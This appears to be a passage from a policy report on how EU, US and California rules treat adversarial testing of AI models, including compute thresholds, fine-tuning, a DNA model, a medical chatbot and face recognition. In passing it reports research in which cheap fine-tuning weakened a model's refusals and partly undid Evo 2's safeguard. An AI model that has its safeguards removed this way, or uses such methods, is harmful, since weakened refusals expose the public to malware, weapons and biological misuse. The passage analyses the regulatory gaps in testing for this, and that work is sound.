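A separate rule covers responsibility for the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies one becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For example, if a hospital fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, at about six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If training the original took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 50,000 times what the hospital used.

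The European Commission defends this approach in its *General FAQ* because it lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of the effect on safeguards. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with one training pass over a set of ordinary requests, which would use far less computation than the threshold.

### The United States

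In October 2023, a US executive order required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the federal government, but it did not require a particular score. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California has since made the 10²⁶ threshold part of state law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require outside testing or prescribe any particular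 attack.

| Training computation | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations, mainly on biological sequences | US reporting duty | Revoked in 2025 |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| 10²⁶ operations | US reporting duty for other models | Revoked in 2025 |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's frontier law | In force since January 2026 |

NIST's guidance, including its AI Risk Management Framework and a companion profile for generative AI, recommends adversarial testing for many kinds of system. The guidance is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

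Medical AI has stricter federal rules. If a company intends its software to diagnose or treat disease, the software may be a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review it before sale. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must also submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. In its guidance, the FDA recommends threat modelling and penetration testing. As in the EU, these duties depend on the product's intended use, so they apply to a small classifier as well as a large language model.

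### A biological model below the threshold

The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters. Its training took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per letter. This is about 22% of the EU's threshold and 2% of California's, but 22 times the biological threshold in the revoked US order.

The Commission can designate models below 10²⁵, but only if they are general-purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists criteria for such a decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and types of input and output such as biological sequences. To designate a biological model, the Commission would have to argue that a model which does many tasks within biology, and almost none outside it, is general enough. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific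 research. Evo 2's developers therefore probably have no duty under these laws to repeat the fine-tuning attacks that Wei and colleagues tried.

The Code does cover one route to the same harm, because signatories have to test a general-purpose model with the kinds of tools people are likely to connect to it. If biologists commonly let a frontier model operate DNA software, the model's developer should test the two together, even though no such duty applies to the DNA software on its own.

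### A medical chatbot built on a frontier model

Suppose a company fine-tunes a frontier model into a chatbot that tells patients what their symptoms might mean. The original developer has to test the frontier model for systemic risks. In the EU, the chatbot would probably count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. That would make it a high-risk system, and the company would have to meet Article 15 of the AI Act from August 2028. Medical-device law already applies, and the Commission may remove AI Act duties that overlap with it if patients keep the same level of protection.

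US federal law exempts some software that helps doctors make decisions from regulation as a medical device, if the doctors can check the reasons for its advice. The exemption does not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly, so the FDA could treat it as a device.

Neither set of rules clearly makes anyone responsible for checking whether fine-tuning has weakened the chatbot's refusals on malware or weapons. The frontier developer tested an earlier version, and a medical assessment concentrates on harm to patients. The hospital booking assistant could fall outside even the medical rules because its intended purpose is to arrange appointments, although a patient may still mention chest pain to it. Negligence law might make the hospital pay for a bad answer, but only after someone had suffered harm.

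### A face-recognition system

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd, as high-risk. The Act also bans some uses, including untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases, and restricts live identification by police in public places. Permitted identification systems will have to meet Article 15 from December 2027, unless the exemption for older systems applies.

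The Act excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, so the bank could use the same recognition model for its face check with no Article 15 duty. This exclusion makes sense for privacy, because a customer who logs in has chosen to take part, but it makes less sense for security, because a criminal with a silicone mask has more to gain from fooling the bank. The bank can require tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3, but that standard sets no pass mark.

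No general US federal law requires red-teaming of face recognition, but regulators can act under consumer law. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for five years, after finding that it had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The agency also complained that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

### Should lawmakers close the gaps?

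The case for new rules is strongest for biological models. They can be risky even when they are too small for general rules to cover, and once a developer has released the weights, nobody can withdraw them. Restoring the 10²³ threshold would cover models such as Evo 2. However, the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its biological danger. A large model trained on crop genomes may be less worrying than a small one trained on human viruses. A university group may also be unable to afford specialist testers.

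A rule based on training data and measured abilities would be better targeted. It could require tests for models trained on data from viruses that infect people, and for very large biological models whose developers say they excluded such data. The second group matters because Wei and colleagues partly undid that safeguard in Evo 2. The rule would still do little about developers in countries that did not adopt it, and governments might have to pay for the tests.

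For fine-tuned models, lawmakers could require less than a full frontier evaluation, such as publishing the results of a short refusal test run before and after fine-tuning. The test would cost little but would miss hidden triggers and small changes. Opponents of even this requirement point out that thousands of small firms adapt models for harmless purposes, and that filling in a form may replace thinking about the product's real risks. Lawmakers could partly address this objection by exempting tools that only the builder's own staff can use, since far fewer people could exploit a weakened refusal in those than in a public medical chatbot.
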